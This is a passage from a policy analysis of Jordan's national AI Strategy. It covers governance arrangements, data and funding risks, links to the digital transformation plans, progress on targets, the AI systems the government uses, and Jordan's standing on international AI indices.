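This arrangement has two weak points. The Ministry is responsible, alone or with others, for 23 of the first 39 projects, so the unit would often be checking its own colleagues' work. And if another ministry, such as Health, falls behind on a project, the unit can report the delay but can't order that ministry to speed up. The Ministry seems to have expected this second problem. The strategy suggests a mechanism for evaluating ministers and officials on how well they carry out national plans, though it doesn't name anyone to run the mechanism.

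### Data, money and other risks

The Ministry had already found that the government's data were not ready for AI. The strategy therefore proposes a public data authority that would supply data and make them easier to access. It also proposes a national data strategy covering the economic value of data, ownership and secure sharing, staff skills, and technology such as cloud storage.

The Ministry made the authority responsible for two of the twelve risks in its risk table: a lack of data for a project, and data owners refusing to cooperate. But the authority didn't exist when the cabinet approved the strategy, so until the government created the authority, nobody would have had clear responsibility for either risk.

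The Ministry rated six of the risks as high:

- university graduates without the skills that AI specialists need;
- a lack of real government support, through funding or changes in the law;
- breaches of privacy and data security;
- laws that fall behind the technology;
- a lack of funding;
- the misuse of AI in ways that harm society.

If domestic funding is weak, the Ministry plans to seek foreign grants and support, and the strategy makes it responsible for approaching donors. The strategy also calls for an AI line in the state budget every year, but it can't appropriate the money itself.

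Foreign donors could fund projects that the government can't afford. Japan's development agency, JICA, was already a partner in card 3, an assessment of how ready public institutions were for AI. But donors may prefer to finance training and pilot projects and leave the government to pay for running a system year after year. The cards would be more useful to donors and the government if they included costs.

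Beside the funding risk, the Ministry notes that investment in AI in the Arab region could reach $320 billion by 2030. Earlier, the strategy gives the same figure as the accounting firm PwC's forecast of AI's total economic impact in the Middle East. Economic impact is very different from investment, and the forecast does not estimate how much investors might put into Jordan.

The responses to other risks are also thin. The Ministry proposes to counter misuse through early detection, monitoring and enforcement of the Code of Ethics, which has no penalties. To address public distrust, the only risk it rates as low, it wants all AI software to be able to explain and justify its decisions. That requirement would rule out many machine-learning systems if the government took it literally.

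### The wider economic and digital plans

The AI Strategy is one of a set of government plans. The broadest is the Economic Modernisation Vision, launched in June 2022, which runs until 2033. According to the Ministry, the Vision contains at least 47 initiatives on communications, information technology, the digital economy and entrepreneurship, across 17 sectors and sub-sectors. The planned data authority also comes from the Vision, and fit with the Vision was one of the criteria for choosing AI applications.

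The English edition of the AI Strategy gives the impression that the Vision singles out AI as one of the most important service sectors. The Arabic edition describes the Vision's goals more generally, as more competitive service sectors and the use of modern technology.

When the Ministry wrote the AI Strategy, the government's plan for digital services was the first Digital Transformation Strategy, for 2021–2025. The Ministry presents the AI Strategy as an extension of that plan and of other digital policies, and lists updating the plan among the responses to privacy and security risks.

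The cabinet approved the second Digital Transformation Strategy on 23 November 2025, according to Petra's *National Digital Transformation Strategy Anchored in Clear, Future-Driven Vision* (2025). It has 57 projects for 2026–2028, so it overlaps with the last two years of the AI Strategy. It relies on AI, among other technologies, throughout. In the Ministry's *الاستراتيجية الأردنية للتحول الرقمي والخطة التنفيذية 2026–2028*, the government plans to use machine learning to forecast needs and allocate resources, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to deal with the public.

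Project 5 extends the Sanad chatbot from card 31. People could reach it by WhatsApp or telephone, and it would carry out at least 20 services on their behalf. Work starts in 2026 and has no end date, whereas the AI Strategy scheduled it to finish in 2026. A chatbot that submits applications can do more damage than one that only answers questions, but the project sheet doesn't explain how a person would approve or reverse its actions.

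Other projects in the new plan also involve AI:

- Project 9 is a system for managing medicines and medical supplies in Ministry of Health facilities from 2025 to 2028. It would predict shortages and warn staff about medicines close to their expiry date. The AI Strategy's health cards on scans, X-rays and emergency queues don't cover this.
- Project 12 sets national rules for managing data, including their use in AI, and creates a single register of basic data on people, businesses, places and services. The Ministry shares responsibility for it with the Digital Transformation Unit in the Prime Ministry, so the work can begin without a separate data authority.
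- Project 33 includes a national guide to specialised digital skills, AI among them. It would also train at least 100 instructors, who would teach at least 2,500 people.

The new plan also provides for a review of digital legislation, including the rules on AI, which largely overlaps with card 27. It includes test environments where entrepreneurs can try out self-driving vehicles, drones and robots. These would extend the sandbox idea in the AI Policy 2020 to private companies.

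Under the new plan, government bodies report on their digital projects to the Digital Transformation Unit, which reports to the cabinet, whereas the AI Strategy's reports go through the National Council for Entrepreneurship. The Sanad chatbot is in both plans, so two bodies could report to the cabinet on the same project.

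## How much of the AI Strategy has been carried out?

As of December 2026, with a year of the AI Strategy left, the government is using several AI systems, and its training of civil servants was on schedule according to the latest figures. But its progress reports don't show how many of the strategy's 68 projects are finished.

The Ministry's *تقرير المتابعة والتقييم السنوي لعام 2025* (Annual Monitoring and Evaluation Report for 2025) is the fullest official account. It gives completion rates for the Ministry's entrepreneurship strategy and its video games and e-sports strategy, but not for the AI Strategy. The Ministry may well have that figure, since card 1 was meant to automate project tracking.

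Two achievements in the report match particular projects in the Strategy. In 2025 the Ministry finished a professional standard for AI and the criteria for classifying AI companies. The criteria (card 16) were due in 2024–2025, so they were on time. The report doesn't list the criteria, so it's unclear whether they include compliance with the Code of Ethics.

### Progress on the six targets

Other figures come from the slides of a December 2025 presentation by Arabiyat, who heads the Ministry's AI directorate, and from the latest Government AI Readiness Index, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at Oxford Insights.

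| Target for 2027 | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more AI researchers and papers | None | – |
| More investment and 50 new AI start-ups | 19% of technology start-ups specialise in AI; no count of new ones | Arabiyat |
| 15,000 people trained | 9,000 civil servants by the end of 2025 | Evaluation report |
| Greater awareness of AI in 50 government institutions | 18 institutions assessed | Arabiyat |
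| 20% improvement in the readiness index | 63rd of 195 countries, up from 80th of 160 | Iida and colleagues |
| 25 government projects that use AI | No official count; about seven named systems | Ministry and press reports |

The closest figures to a measure of research are those for university courses. Arabiyat counts 27 universities that teach AI and 11,700 students, compared with 20 universities and about 3,000 students in the strategy. Enrolment seems to have almost quadrupled, but the new total includes data science students, and the new university count includes diplomas. Some of the growth is probably real, but it does not show that Jordan has more AI researchers.

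The start-up figure is a percentage, and Arabiyat doesn't give the total number of start-ups, so it can't be converted into a count. It also can't be compared with the 75 companies in the strategy, which included established firms. There is no figure for investment in AI either. The package that Smirat announced in November 2026 might help, but the announcement doesn't show that any money has been spent.

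Training is the clearest success. The Ministry planned to train 3,000 civil servants a year and had trained 9,000 after three years. To stay on schedule, it needs to reach 12,000 by the end of 2026. It rates the project as 60% complete, which matches 9,000 of the planned 15,000. The courses introduce AI and the Code of Ethics, with separate tracks for leaders, ordinary employees and specialists. The Ministry doesn't report how many people took each track or what they could do afterwards. The strategy's target was about teaching AI skills, but a short introduction for a clerk would count the same as a technical course for a programmer.

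Senior officials have their own AI course. In September 2026 the Prime Ministry held the third workshop of this six-month programme for secretaries-general and directors-general, according to Ammon News' *Prime Ministry holds third AI for government leaders workshop* (2026). Germany and the European Union fund the course, which covers AI governance and how to prepare an institution for AI. This is useful because the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship had listed managers' poor understanding of AI among the strategy's risks.

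Progress toward the target of 50 institutions is harder to judge. The Ministry assessed 18, just over a third of the target, but the 9,000 trainees may come from many more institutions. Arabiyat also reports that awareness of AI rose by 26%, but does not explain how the Ministry measured this.

### The assessments and the Japanese pilots

The Ministry's readiness assessment included the ministries of health, education, labour, finance and agriculture, the National Cybersecurity Centre, and the Ministry itself, among others. The AI Strategy called for a detailed report on each institution's readiness and a roadmap for its use of AI. According to Arabiyat, the results include more than 45 workshops, more than 3,000 trained employees (who may overlap with the 9,000) and more than 400 "transformational projects". She doesn't say whether any of these projects have been built, but with 400 from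 18 institutions, most are probably proposals.

The pilots with the Japanese aid agency JICA went further. The joint project was due to run from November 2022 to January 2026, and its aim was to get government, companies and universities to build AI systems together. The Ministry's *AI in Jordan*, a brochure about the project, describes the procedure:

1. An AI Steering Committee chooses a pilot.
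2. The government body that will use the system assigns a member of staff, and a university assigns a professor, who can bring in students.
3. The partners write the specifications, and a private company wins the work through an open tender.
4. The group builds the system, with technical advice from JICA's experts.

This design seems sensible because each pilot brings researchers together with a user from the start. It also gives local companies some government business. But the brochure doesn't explain who pays for a system after the pilot ends, and the Ministry's evaluation report still lists the lack of a lasting funding arrangement as a weakness in its digital work.

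According to the Ministry's AI web page, the project was to produce four working examples from the AI Strategy. The page doesn't list them, but it has news of AI projects for electricity, farming, tourism in Aqaba and tax, and these may be the four.

### AI systems in use

The electricity project forecasts demand on the grid, as card 38 proposed. The card scheduled it for 2025–2027, but according to the Ministry's *International Indicators Of Artificial Intelligence*, Oxford Insights had already mentioned it in the 2024 readiness index. The Ministry credits the project with making the grid more efficient and reducing reliance on conventional reserves, but gives no supporting figures, such as the average forecasting error before and after the project.

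Ask Aqaba is a digital assistant for tourism in Jordan's Red Sea port. The Income and Sales Tax Department has also adopted AI techniques, and another model predicts soil fertility for farmers. The Ministry reports no results for any of them, such as how often the assistant answers correctly or how much extra tax the department has collected. Results matter most for the tax system, because wrongly suspecting a tax return could cost someone money.

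In 2025 the Ministry used AI to clean up government databases, processing more than 2 million records of the *tawjihi*, the school-leaving examination, and standardising more than 2.5 million land records. The Ministry had identified in 2022 that its data were not ready for AI, and this work addresses that weakness. The figures do not show how many errors remain.

The most widely used system is Siraj, an assistant that answers questions from pupils and teachers using the Jordanian school curriculum. Arabiyat put its users at more than 191,000 in December 2025. By May 2026 it had 1,331,000, according to Ammon News' *Crown Prince at vanguard of national scheme to shape technological future* (2026). That is about seven times as many, but the count may include pupils who tried Siraj only once. Neither source reports whether pupils who use it learn more. Giving Siraj to some schools before others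 could have tested this, but such a trial gets harder to run as more pupils use it.

A separate schools platform, Ajyal, uses AI to provide data on schools, teachers and examination results. It brings the number of named systems to about seven, counting the database work as one. The government may have others that it hasn't publicised, but it would need about 18 of them to reach the target of 25.

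The Ministry has reported less progress on the legal projects. The system for monitoring compliance with AI ethics (card 26) and the review of AI legislation (card 27) were both due in 2025–2026, but the Ministry mentions neither among its achievements for 2025.

### Who is in charge now?

In early 2025, King Abdullah II asked Prime Minister Jafar Hassan to form and chair the National Council for Future Technology. Crown Prince Al Hussein guides the Council's work, Smirat is its vice-chairman, and its members include private-sector specialists. Its projects include Siraj, digital signatures, a digital health centre and improvements to the Sanad app.

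The Council seems to launch and coordinate a few prominent projects, which the Ministry and other departments then help to build and expand. This arrangement has an advantage over the AI Strategy's supervision unit because a prime minister can order a slow department to speed up. But projects without such a sponsor could fall behind unnoticed. A system for checking compliance with an ethics code, for example, is a less attractive project for a royal initiative than a chatbot for schoolchildren.

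The Council is also very different from the ministerial committee in the AI Policy 2020. Neither the Ministry's AI web page nor its evaluation report mentions that committee. Part of the committee's work went to the AI Steering Committee, which dates from March 2023 and chose the JICA pilots. The Minister picks the Steering Committee's members from government, universities and industry. It supervises the strategy and proposes measures to strengthen AI in Jordan. As a group of experts, it has less power over other departments than a committee of ministers would have had.

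The policy called for a sandbox where government bodies could test AI applications, and one exists in a different form. In his foreword to the ITU profile, Smirat wrote that the government had launched a sandbox called INNSAN, where start-ups can safely try out digital tools that improve public services. It isn't specifically for AI. The policy's four-year review was due by December 2024, but the Ministry's web page still describes the original policy's aims, and the evaluation report's list of current policies includes no newer AI policy. If the review took place, it doesn't seem to have produced a revised text.

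### The Government AI Readiness Index

Up to the 2024 edition, the index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. It did not measure whether the services worked or whether a country had carried out its plans. Jordan's results were:

| Edition | Jordan's rank | Countries | Rank as a share of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80th | 160 | 50% |
| 2022 | 63rd | 181 | 35% |
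| 2023 | 55th | 193 | 28% |
| 2024 | 49th | 188 | 26% |
| 2025 | 63rd | 195 | 32% |

The big rise in 2022 came before the strategy's first year. Jordan's score for the index's "government" pillar rose from 38.26 to 67.54, and analysts attributed this to the publication of the AI Strategy, according to UNIDO's *Jordan improves its position in Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2023). In its brochure, the Ministry also credits the strategy, together with the Code of Ethics. A government could therefore gain 17 places largely by publishing documents. A readiness index can reasonably count a plan, since having one is part of being ready, but this makes the index a poor measure of whether Jordan followed the plan.

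The 2025 edition has a broader scope, covering how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, and it has six pillars instead of three. The fall from 49th to 63rd could therefore come from the new method, faster progress in other countries, or both. The January 2026 version corrects errors in the scores and rankings that Oxford Insights had published a month earlier.

Jordan scores 79.99 out of 100 for public-sector adoption, far above the Middle East and North Africa average of about 48. This pillar includes the delivery of digital services, so Sanad probably raises the score. Jordan's lowest scores are 48.26 for AI infrastructure and 35.47 for development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry, skilled people and the spread of AI through the economy. In the 2024 edition, Jordan ranked fifth among Arab countries, ahead of Bahrain and Egypt, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan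 ranks 49th globally in 2024 AI Readiness Index* (2025). Both countries now rank above Jordan.

Jordan has met its targets for both rank and score, although the change of method makes the comparison of scores close to meaningless. It aimed for 64th place and ranked 63rd. Its target score was about 53. The 2025 ranking table gives no overall scores, but Jordan's can be calculated from its component scores. Weights of 25% each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public-sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience reproduce the totals that Iida and colleagues give for Saudi Arabia, India and Kazakhstan. The same weights give Jordan 56.07, which is 26% above its starting score.

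The Ministry missed its own harder goal for 2025, which was 47th place. Of the 15 indicators with results for that year, this was one of three on which it achieved less than 90% of its target.

The Ministry then switched its targets from rank to score, aiming for 56.07 in 2026, 56.17 in 2027 and 56.27 in 2028. A good argument for the switch is that a country's rank can fall when others improve. But the 2026 target is Jordan's current score, so meeting it requires no improvement, and the later targets rise by 0.1 points a year.

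### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), from the Global Center on AI Governance, is a better guide to whether a country protects people. It covers government policies, enabling conditions such as institutions and cybersecurity, and the role of civil society, according to *Jordan's rise in Global AI Index* (Bitar, 2026). Nidal Bitar heads int@j, the association of Jordan's technology companies.

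Jordan came 49th of 135 countries and territories in 2026 and second in its region. Its score was 40.46 out of 100, against a regional average of 32.07, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*. The results by area are uneven:

- 20th for labour and skills (61.91 points);
- 34th for the use of AI in public services (43.44);
- 61st for trust and safety (39.03);
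- 74th for ethics and sustainability (30.82).

This pattern fits the government's record. It has spent three years training civil servants and putting AI into services, but has put much less effort into safeguards. Bitar credits the skills result mostly to private companies that retrain young people, and that explanation may also be right.

Jordan ranked only 75th on enabling conditions and scored zero for publicly disclosing the algorithmic systems that government uses, according to Jordan News' *Experts Urge Jordan to Update National AI Strategy*. The zero is the most serious result in either index, because people can't object, or ask for the explanation that the Code of Ethics recommends, if they don't know that an AI system was involved. A public register listing each system, its purpose and the responsible agency would be an inexpensive remedy and would also show whether the government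 had reached its target of 25 projects.

### Should the strategy be revised?

Al-Ghad's *كيف يمكن للأردن مواصلة تقدمه في مؤشر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) reported on 17 August that technology experts' top recommendation after the GIRAI results came out was to update the strategy. Experts differ on what the update should include. Hani Al-Batsh, a digital transformation expert, told Jordan News that Jordan still adopts more AI than it produces, and that people mostly use generative AI to speed up their own work. He wants national data platforms, more computing power and products that Jordan can export. Hamza Al-Akaileh, an AI and data governance specialist, wants faster rules on responsible AI and more applications in Arabic.

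Wasfi Al-Safadi, a telecommunications expert, is more concerned with rights. He wants binding rules beyond banking, protection for children, and disclosure when government uses algorithms. Bitar also wants binding laws on AI governance and data privacy, along with sandboxes and more open government data. Since a technology lobby might be expected to resist regulation, his support weakens the case for relying on a voluntary code for the industry's sake.

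The government's account is more optimistic. In June 2026 Smirat told Ammon News that the Ministry had put more than 83% of eligible services online and would reach 100% by the end of the year. The Ministry named the Digital Transformation Strategy for 2026–2028 and wider use of AI as its next priorities. Putting services online is an achievement in digital government, but it doesn't answer the experts' criticisms, because an online service needn't involve any AI.

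In its evaluation, the Ministry largely agrees with the critics about data. It lists small stocks of data in government bodies, poor data quality and weak sharing between agencies, as well as staff shortages. Al-Batsh also names data quality. Starting a revision with data would make sense, since the remaining applications depend on usable data. The AI Strategy already provides for periodic review, so the Ministry wouldn't need a new law to begin.
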